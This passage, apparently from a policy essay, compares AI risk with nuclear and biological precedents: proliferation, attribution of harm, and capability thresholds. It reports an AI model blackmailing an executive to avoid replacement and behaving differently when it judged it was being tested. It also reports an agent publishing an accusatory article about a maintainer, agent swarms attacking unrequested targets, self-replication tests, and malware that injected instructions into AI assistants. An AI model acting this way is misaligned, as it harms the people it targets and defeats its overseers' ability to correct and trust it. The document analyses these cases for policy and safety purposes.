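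The AI group generally got further before failing and did better on some individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them grew human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though plausible values range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

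So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would need to obtain.

Bad advice from the models was a problem as well as participants' clumsy lab work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 AI users had chosen the right materials before starting the practical work, yet only 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right materials and method, and many of the others had followed bad advice from the models.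 So up to 41 per cent of those with a sound plan succeeded. The 29 may have been more able to begin with, so better advice might not have helped everyone as much. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

The UK AI Security Institute reports a larger benefit for planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. This is consistent with the trial, since a plan is easier to write than to carry out.

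All this evidence goes out of date quickly. At a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one expert complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 had used models from 2022. The 153-person trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025. At that time, a lack of laboratory skill still limited what novices could do. It probably still does, but the trial cannot show how much.

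### Verdict: slow to make, fast to copy

The slow spread of nuclear weapons *transfers with changes* to the production of frontier models. Only a few organisations can afford the equipment for either, and governments can slow others down by withholding what they need. For AI, that means chips instead of fissile material, and the delay is months or a few years instead of decades. This verdict would change to *fails* if developers could reach the frontier with a few hundred chips, or if costs kept falling as fast as the comparison between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 suggests.

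The slow spread of nuclear weapons does not carry over to AI once a model's weights are public. Like a pathogen, a released model can multiply from a single copy, and it spreads even more easily because copying a file takes no laboratory skill. Future models could spread more slowly if all the leading developers stopped publishing dangerous weights and could protect them from theft.

The need for laboratory skill makes it harder to use pathogens as weapons. This protection *transfers* to biological attacks planned with AI, at least for now, because someone still has to carry out the plan. It does not apply to cyberattacks. The conclusion about biological attacks would change if a new trial found that novices using current models completed the core laboratory tasks far more often than novices without them, or if automated laboratories became available to anyone without vetting. GovAI's *Coding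 Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can already do some biological design work on their own, and that automating the laboratory work may also become possible.

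## Whether harm can be traced to its source

When a dangerous capability has spread too far to contain, governments rely on finding the people who misuse it. A state can threaten retaliation only against an attacker it can name. A victim seeking compensation has to show a court whose conduct or product caused the loss, and engineers need to know what caused an accident before they can prevent another. An accident inquiry can take years and still be useful if it identifies a probable cause, but a president deciding whether to bomb another country must identify the attacker correctly and may have only days to do it.

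### Missiles and smuggled bombs

It is usually easy to tell who fired a nuclear missile. American infrared satellites detect the heat of the missile's exhaust soon after launch. Radars then track the missile, and computers project its path back to the launch site. A missile launched from the open ocean is harder to trace to a country, though few countries have submarines that could have fired it.

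The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) treats open and secret nuclear attacks separately, because a bomb hidden in a shipping container has no flight path to trace back to the attacker. Early warning and the ability to strike back deter open attacks, but deterring a secret one requires nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material or bomb debris to work out where it came from.

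Analysts begin with isotopes, which they measure by mass spectrometry, a way of sorting atoms by weight. The share of plutonium-240 in plutonium rises the longer the fuel stays in a reactor, so a share below about 7 per cent suggests that someone made the plutonium for weapons. Isotopes can also date the material. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years, and purification removes the americium, so

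years since purification ≈ (14.3 ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + americium-241 atoms ÷ plutonium-241 atoms).

If a sample has one americium atom for every three of plutonium-241, someone last purified it about six years ago. The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* describes how the shape of small particles could also help show which process enriched the uranium in a terrorist's bomb. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which does some nuclear forensics for the US government, is still developing this method.

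None of these measurements identifies a country by itself. Analysts must compare them with samples or records from known plants, many of which belong to foreign governments. In 1999 Bulgarian customs officers found a few grams of highly enriched uranium in a car. American scientists worked out that the uranium was reprocessed reactor fuel and that its wax and lead packaging probably came from eastern Europe, but they could not identify the plant it came from. The trade publication Domestic Preparedness calls the record in such smuggling cases mixed at best.

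Even a perfect forensic match would show only who made the nuclear material. A terrorist might have stolen it, so investigators would still need police work and intelligence, which the National Academies say may be more important than the laboratory results. Forensics may be most useful for clearing a suspect, since blaming an innocent country could start a war. Nobody has yet had to trace a nuclear explosion in a city, so the evidence that the method would work there comes from exercises and seized material.

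### The anthrax letters and the origin of Covid-19

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the FBI spent 600,000 working hours on the case, interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses on six continents and had help from 29 laboratories.

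The laboratories soon identified the Ames strain, which scientists had first isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. This only partly narrowed the search, because the US Army had shared the strain with laboratories around the world. Some colonies grown from the spores in the letters looked unusual, and scientists traced the differences to particular mutations. They developed tests for four of these mutations and used them on Ames samples collected from other laboratories. The results pointed to a flask called RMR-1029 at the Army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland.

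Meanwhile the government had publicly named the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick scientist. The attorney general had called him a "person of interest" in 2002, and he received a settlement worth $5.8 million in June 2008. A month later Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, died after an overdose as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins acted alone and closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years after the attacks.

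The National Research Council found the genetic link weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The spores in the letters were consistent with those in the flask, but some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, and investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. The spores had also not come straight from the flask, so someone would have had to grow a new batch. The council estimated that preparation could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. It gave no view on Ivins's guilt. Its chair called the science "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011).

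The investigation into Covid-19 has produced even less certainty. The World Health Organization asked 27 experts to assess its origin, and after more than three years they concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested a jump from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO (2025)). They left the alternatives open because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. Most of the group repeated this assessment in *Nature* in early 2026, in an article excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

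Virologists are more confident than that. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes studies showing that the earliest known COVID-19 cases clustered around one market, where the virus was present in the same area as animals that can catch it. Michael Worobey, who worked on the studies, put the odds that a laboratory leak would produce such a cluster by coincidence at 1 in 10,000. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

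According to HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low*, however, the CIA reassessed information it already had and judged in January 2025, with "low confidence", that a research-related origin was more likely. CBS News reported that the FBI and the Energy Department had already favoured a leak, the Energy Department also with low confidence. Intelligence officials quoted in CP24's *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab* (2025) said the question might never be resolved without Chinese cooperation.

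In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The title presents a laboratory origin as fact, but the agencies issued no new joint conclusion (South Asian Herald, *Gabbard releases declassified COVID origin files reigniting lab leak debate*). One of the documents, a 2020 assessment from the Livermore laboratory, found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the capabilities a leak would have required. It did not conclude that a leak had happened, according to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for the release of such records. In November a retired CIA officer was still disputing the government's reasons for withholding other records (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges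 secrecy over COVID origins records*).

The FBI could subpoena samples from American laboratories and still needed years for its investigation, while the WHO can only request samples. Investigators of an AI disaster would likewise be able to compel evidence from a developer in their own country but only request it from one in a rival state.

Investigators tracing a leaked AI model would also lack a kind of evidence that helped in the anthrax case. Bacteria mutate as they multiply, so two cultures of one strain gradually become distinguishable. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so if one of 200 employees with access leaks the weights, the leaked copy will not show whose it was unless the developer secretly marked each copy beforehand.

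### Four questions about an AI system

"Who did it?" is too vague a question when AI is involved, because it can mean any of the following:

- Which model produced the output or took the action?
- Who was using the model?
- Who trained it, or altered it afterwards?
- Did any person intend the result?

The best evidence of which model was used is usually a provider's log. Companies that offer a model over the internet normally store what users send and what the model returns, at least for a while, so they can search for a suspicious text or command. But logs can expire before an investigation ends. In 2025, OpenAI's standard period for keeping the logs it used to detect abuse by software developers was 30 days, with exceptions, and some customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Under the 30-day standard, an inquiry as slow as the anthrax one would have begun searching years after the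 logs expired.

Without logs, investigators can look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses each token and a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into a "green" and a "red" list, and makes the model favour green ones. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count. If the lists are equally long, ordinary text is about half green, and the test score for a text of T tokens is

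z = (green tokens − T/2) ÷ √(T/4).

A 200-token text with 140 green tokens scores about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts. If someone rewords it until only 110 tokens are green, the score falls to 1.4, and about one ordinary text in eleven would score as high. Google has used a related watermark, SynthID, in its Gemini models. Watermarks work poorly on short texts and on computer code, where the model has little choice of wording. The software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, so someone who runs the weights privately can leave that step out.

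Models also have distinctive writing habits. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97 per cent of the time. This method needs no cooperation from the model's owner. But the program only had to choose among five well-known chatbots, whereas thousands of altered models are available online, and distillation can pass one model's habits to another. In December 2024, for example, users found that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT.

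An AI provider's logs can link a request to an account, but the account may not belong to the culprit. In August 2025 attackers slipped malicious code into Nx, a popular programming tool. On each infected computer, the code looked for AI assistants the owner had installed and told them to search for passwords and keys. The providers' logs would have shown the victims making these requests. Attackers also steal the keys that customers use to access paid AI services. One group used stolen keys to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft traced the group with the help of a court order that let it seize the group's website, and in February 2025 publicly named four members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

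Anthropic has made the most prominent attributions. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it. It had "high confidence" in the attribution, but security researchers complained that it had published none of the technical traces others would need to check it, and China rejected the accusation. In August 2025 Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. It identified that person only by a code name, which suggests that a company can cut off an attacker's access without knowing who they are, or at least without naming them.

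The distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 show that metadata can help identify the people behind an account even when they try to hide. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic nevertheless said that it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These are strong claims, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and only Anthropic has the logs.

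If investigators obtain a model's weights, they can compare them with those of published models to find which one it was built from, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Sometimes the model's behaviour is enough to identify its origin. In 2024 a group of Stanford students released a model that could read ancient Chinese characters from a collection of bamboo slips. Engineers in Beijing recognised the skill because they had prepared the training data for it and never published the data. The students withdrew the model and apologised. These methods can identify the original model, but they are much less help in finding an anonymous person who removed its safeguards.

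Logs contain the user's instructions, but these are unreliable evidence of intent because users can lie. The operators of the Chinese campaign told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Researchers can also be mistaken for criminals. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known ransomware powered by AI, which used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write its attack code. The program named the model, but ESET did not know who had written the program or why until a team at New York University explained that it was their experiment.

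### The same attack by two routes

Suppose a criminal has an AI agent break into a hospital's network, copy the patient records and write a ransom note. The criminal could use a company's monitored service or run an open-weight model on a private machine.

| | Monitored service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | The provider can match the commands to its logs | Perhaps a guess from the style, unless investigators seize the machine |
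| Who used it | An account, with payment details and network addresses, any of which may be stolen or false | No account exists |
| Who trained or altered it | The provider knows | The original developer may be known, but probably not whoever altered it |
| Whether anyone intended it | The instructions are on record, though they may contain lies | The instructions stay on the criminal's machine |

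The provider might also notice the attack in progress and close the account. Nobody can do this with the downloaded model, and its original developer has no more information than the public.

The hospital's investigators still have the evidence they would have had before AI existed, such as the malicious code, the servers it contacted and the route of the ransom money, and this is often enough to identify the attacker. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber-response agency found malware that used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write its commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to a Russian military intelligence group it had followed for years. The model's Chinese origin did not help the agency identify who was responsible. But ordinary cyber attribution can be slow, and attackers can plant false evidence. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics made their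 code resemble North Korean work, and more than two years passed before American prosecutors charged Russian officers. AI may weaken some of the usual clues too, since a model can write fluent ransom notes in any language and code that shows none of its user's habits.

Many people who run large models privately will rent a server instead of buying chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, which is more than one chip can hold. The rental company knows who paid, and it could keep a record of that without reading what the customer does. No such record exists when someone runs a smaller model on a home computer.

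### When nobody gave the order

All these methods are meant to find the person behind an act, but sometimes there may be no such person. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched Shambaugh and published an article accusing him of prejudice. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack. The operator had also switched the agent between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it did. Shambaugh could not verify the operator's account. If it was true, a threat to punish people who order attacks would not have deterred the operator, who was not planning one.

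Punishment can still make operators more careful, and nuclear law contains a precedent. Under the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for the damage from an accident even if it did nothing wrong, though victims must still show where the damage came from. A similar rule for AI agents would give operators a reason to limit what their agents can do. The rule would have to define who counts as the operator when one company trains a model, another alters it and a customer gives it a task.

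A government could order an attack on another state and then blame its AI. A rival that accepts the excuse invites more such attacks, but retaliating may start a war over a malfunction. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. States could make the same promise about AI, but a warning is credible only if the other side can check it, and the relevant logs would be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. The sabotage threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* partly avoid this problem because they are aimed at a project's owner before any harm occurs.

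It is unclear whether anyone could deter the AI system itself, though there is a little evidence that models respond to being watched. In experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 played a company's email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and had the chance to blackmail the executive responsible. It did so in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Fear of punishment might explain the difference, but the model may instead have recognised what the examiners wanted. A system trying to avoid being shut down might also respond to the threat by hiding better, and if it had copied itself onto stolen servers, there would be no owner to threaten instead.

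### Where tracing carries over

Likely identification deters attackers, and this feature *transfers with changes* from nuclear weapons to AI that people use through monitored services. Provider logs replace launch tracking and isotope measurements. Developers have used these logs to identify groups within weeks or months, although outsiders have had to take much of the evidence on trust. The verdict would change to *fails* if attackers could routinely hide behind stolen accounts and resellers, or if providers stopped keeping logs. An independent body with access to the logs would make attributions more convincing to courts and to an accused state's allies.

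Tracing harm to its source fails for models that people run privately. Investigators can still catch some culprits by ordinary means, but the model adds little to the evidence and may remove some of it. This would change if developers found marks that survived fine-tuning and identified each copy, or if companies that rent out chips had to verify their customers' identities and keep records of them. Neither would help with weights already on home computers.

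Retaliation also *fails* to deter acts that nobody ordered. The rule that nuclear operators are liable even when they are not at fault *transfers with changes*, if the law defines who counts as the operator of an AI agent and investigators can find them. The rule would also fail if agents commonly ran without an identifiable owner.

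## Whether there is a threshold at which danger begins

Attribution helps only after something has gone wrong. A rule that stops an activity before it does harm needs a threshold. Some thresholds are physical, such as the amount of plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Others depend on how rival states react, and lawmakers choose some for convenience. In the nuclear case the three kinds lie close together, because enough material for a chain reaction is nearly enough for a first bomb, and inspectors based their "significant quantities" on that bomb. With AI the three may be far apart, or may not exist.

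### Critical masses and epidemics

Physicists use the letter k for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In a small lump of plutonium, most neutrons escape through the surface, so k is below one and the reaction dies out. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes. When k reaches one, the lump is critical, and above one the reaction grows. A bare sphere of plutonium becomes critical at roughly 10 kilograms, or much less if something around it reflects neutrons back. At Los Alamos in May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a reflector just above a 6.2-kilogram core. The screwdriver slipped, the reflector dropped, and the core released a burst of radiation that killed Slotin nine days later.

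The reproduction number R does the same job for an epidemic. If 1,000 people are infected, the number of new cases n generations later is 1,000 × Rⁿ:

| Generation | R = 0.9 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 810 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 729 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 656 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 590 | 32,000 |

If each case infects an average of 0.9 others (R = 0.9), an outbreak that starts with 1,000 cases ends after about 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000 cases in all. R depends on people as well as the microbe, since immunity and caution both lower it. If each case would infect two others in a population with no immunity, making slightly more than half the population immune brings R below one. Health officials can therefore end an epidemic without preventing every infection.

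A chain reaction below the threshold can still amplify its input. If an outside source keeps adding neutrons, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − k) times the supply, so a lump with k = 0.5 roughly doubles their number and one with k = 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The reaction stops when the source does. With AI, people may mistake strong amplification for a reaction that sustains itself.

### The first bomb

A state's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, even if the weapon is poor. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. From then on, any government thinking of attacking North Korea had to allow for nuclear retaliation. Libya had given up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said publicly that disarming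 had left Libya open to attack.

The line between having and not having nuclear weapons is less sharp than k = 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and Japan could probably build one fairly quickly. But governments treat the line as real, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a device before 1967. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, see no such line for AI short of superintelligence.

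### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

For a while, researchers thought that larger models might gain abilities without warning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as three-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities did appear this way, a developer might train a slightly larger model and find a danger that had not shown up in any earlier test.

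Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten parts, the model gets each part right with probability p, and only a perfect answer earns credit. The score is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. Partial credit would have shown steady improvement. This explains many of the graphs but is only partly reassuring, because an attacker with a ten-step plan also needs all ten steps to work.

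The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Small changes in a general measure can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives GPT-4 a loss of about 0.91 and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. On the usual definition, this means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose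 from 40 to 47 per cent. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but has not said which. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could therefore use loss to anticipate that new abilities were coming, but not to write rules for specific ones.

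### AI that speeds up its own development

Of the candidates for a threshold in AI, self-accelerating development is the most like criticality. Better models help researchers find better training methods, and those methods produce better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much faster discoveries come when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, with the number of researchers and chips held constant. They add up two effects:

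total feedback = direct effect of past discoveries + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery).

The direct effect alone is too weak to keep progress accelerating, because ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if the total is above one. If the total is below one, progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips, even if research is fully automated.

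By their rough calculation, the total passes one when each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared and is rising. If so, AI development is below the threshold but moving towards it. The 9 per cent figure comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be wrong.

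Other attempts to locate the threshold are no more conclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips for experiments, and got opposite answers from their two models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some new methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Companies that measured these savings while buying more chips may therefore overestimate how fast they could improve without buying more, though Davidson thinks the error is small.

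The speed of each round also matters. A neutron causes the next fission within about ten billionths of a second, too fast for anyone to react, while developers need months to design, train and test a new model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that progress can outpace any exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date, and that it can approach infinity in this way only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero. If AI development passed the threshold, people would probably still have months to notice during the first rounds.

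The best evidence about the actual pace comes from the evaluator METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Different analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

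Cotra (2026) takes the finding very seriously in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Because progress also depends on chips for training and experiments, AI may have to make researchers' labour about ten times as productive to double the overall pace. If the gains compound, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale training of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have adopted the same method later.

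Even if Cotra is right about the cause, a doubling does not show that the feedback has passed one. A lump with k = 0.5 also doubles an outside supply of neutrons, and AI companies still have a large outside supply of new chips and staff. Progress that kept accelerating while both stayed constant would be a clearer sign.

Forecasts differ by years. In February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa published a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, which puts 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes much faster progress since about the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* nevertheless states that an AI able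 to design its own successor without people does not yet exist and is not inevitable.

### AI that can copy and sustain itself

A model would cross a different threshold if it could obtain computers, install itself on them and keep running against its owner's wishes. R would then be the average number of new copies each copy started before someone shut it down. Ordinary software had crossed this threshold by January 2003, when the Slammer worm at first doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

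The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and ran on almost any unpatched server of the right type. A frontier model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive chips. If a copy needs eight H100s at $2 per chip-hour, it costs $384 a day to run, so it has to earn or steal the money, or steal the computing time. In the spring of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on the separate skills needed to replicate themselves. The best ones could rent cloud servers and write simple self-spreading programs, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Models have improved greatly since then.

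The most worrying evidence from 2026 is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wrote in September that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is better evidence that a swarm could break into systems than that it could keep control of them. Breaking into a system is easier than staying there for weeks while its owners try to remove the intruder, and nobody has reported a frontier model staying that long on its own.

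Defenders could lower R much as health officials do. Cloud companies can check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts, and software makers can fix the flaws that copies use to spread. If each copy would otherwise start two more, blocking slightly over half of the attempts would make the population shrink. But a capable model could look for ways around these defences, and would do so faster than a virus evolves.

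### A lead large enough to be decisive

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A lead in AI would be decisive only if its holder could stop rivals from catching up, for example by disabling their data centres, without suffering nuclear retaliation.

Current leads look far too short. The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, and the leading companies keep overtaking each other. On nostalgebraist's reading of the scores, OpenAI pulled ahead after 2024 and Anthropic then overtook it.

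Faster progress would make a lead of the same number of months more valuable. If a rival is eight months behind and everyone advances at twice the old pace, the gap equals sixteen months of progress at the old pace. Ord lists this among the dangers of self-improving AI, because a wider gap makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. Pursuers would benefit from the same acceleration, though, unless the leader kept its best models to itself. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on factors that have little to do with AI scores, such as how well a rival has hidden its missile submarines. No one has proposed a convincing way to measure when a lead becomes decisive, and a state might not find out that its lead was decisive until it used it.

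### Legal thresholds in FLOP

Lawmakers could not wait for researchers to settle these questions, so they chose training compute, which developers can estimate before training begins. The 6 in the usual formula (6 × weights × training tokens) stands for about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

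6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the European threshold and below the American ones:

| Law | Threshold | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical incidents; one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
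| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties for large developers |

METR lists an Illinois bill, SB 315, among the rules for frontier developers. The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model is dangerous. A developer can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that used less compute.

A lump of plutonium behaves quite differently above its critical mass than below it, but no comparable change occurs in a model when its training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold mainly spares small developers from rules meant for large ones. It can do this well even if it is a poor guide to danger, provided that most dangerous models are above it.

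### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

That condition is getting harder to meet. Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the compute, is below every threshold in the table. It has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for each token, and the formula counts only those 32 billion. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, was also below California's threshold if Epoch AI's rough estimate is right.

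Better methods and data explain part of the change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the gain at the frontier may be quite different. If it were the same, a developer using 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 could match a model that would have taken 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2019.

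Developers also make models more capable after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks (Lorica, 2026, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Laws that count all training compute cover reinforcement learning but not inference, so a user can get better results by letting a model reason for hours, or by running a thousand copies and keeping the best answer, without moving the model closer to the threshold.

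Distillation creates another gap, because a student model can be cheap to train even if its teacher was expensive. To address this, the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the student's computing cost more than $5 million.

The relation between compute and ability may have shifted again in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

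More compute alone could hardly explain this. Loss falls roughly as a power of compute (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*), so a company that had been multiplying its compute by four every year would have had to multiply it by about 4⁷, or 16,000, to make loss fall seven times as fast. But OpenAI's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power at about the same time. If so, the steep part of the graph partly reflects OpenAI catching up, and it may not last. OpenAI also concedes that it measured loss on a small amount of text. Whichever explanation is right, some of the gain probably came from better methods, which means the same number of FLOP now produces a more capable model than it did in January.

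Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Companies could agree on limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would catch improvements in pretraining that a FLOP count misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could push companies to do more of it. Mowshowitz adds that losses are hard to compare between companies because they depend on how each company divides text into tokens and on its data.

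### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Developers' own thresholds address the danger more directly, but two leading companies have set them at very different points. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now has a threshold for AI research. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 reserves its "critical" level for a system that does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or for progress five times as fast as in 2024 and sustained for months.

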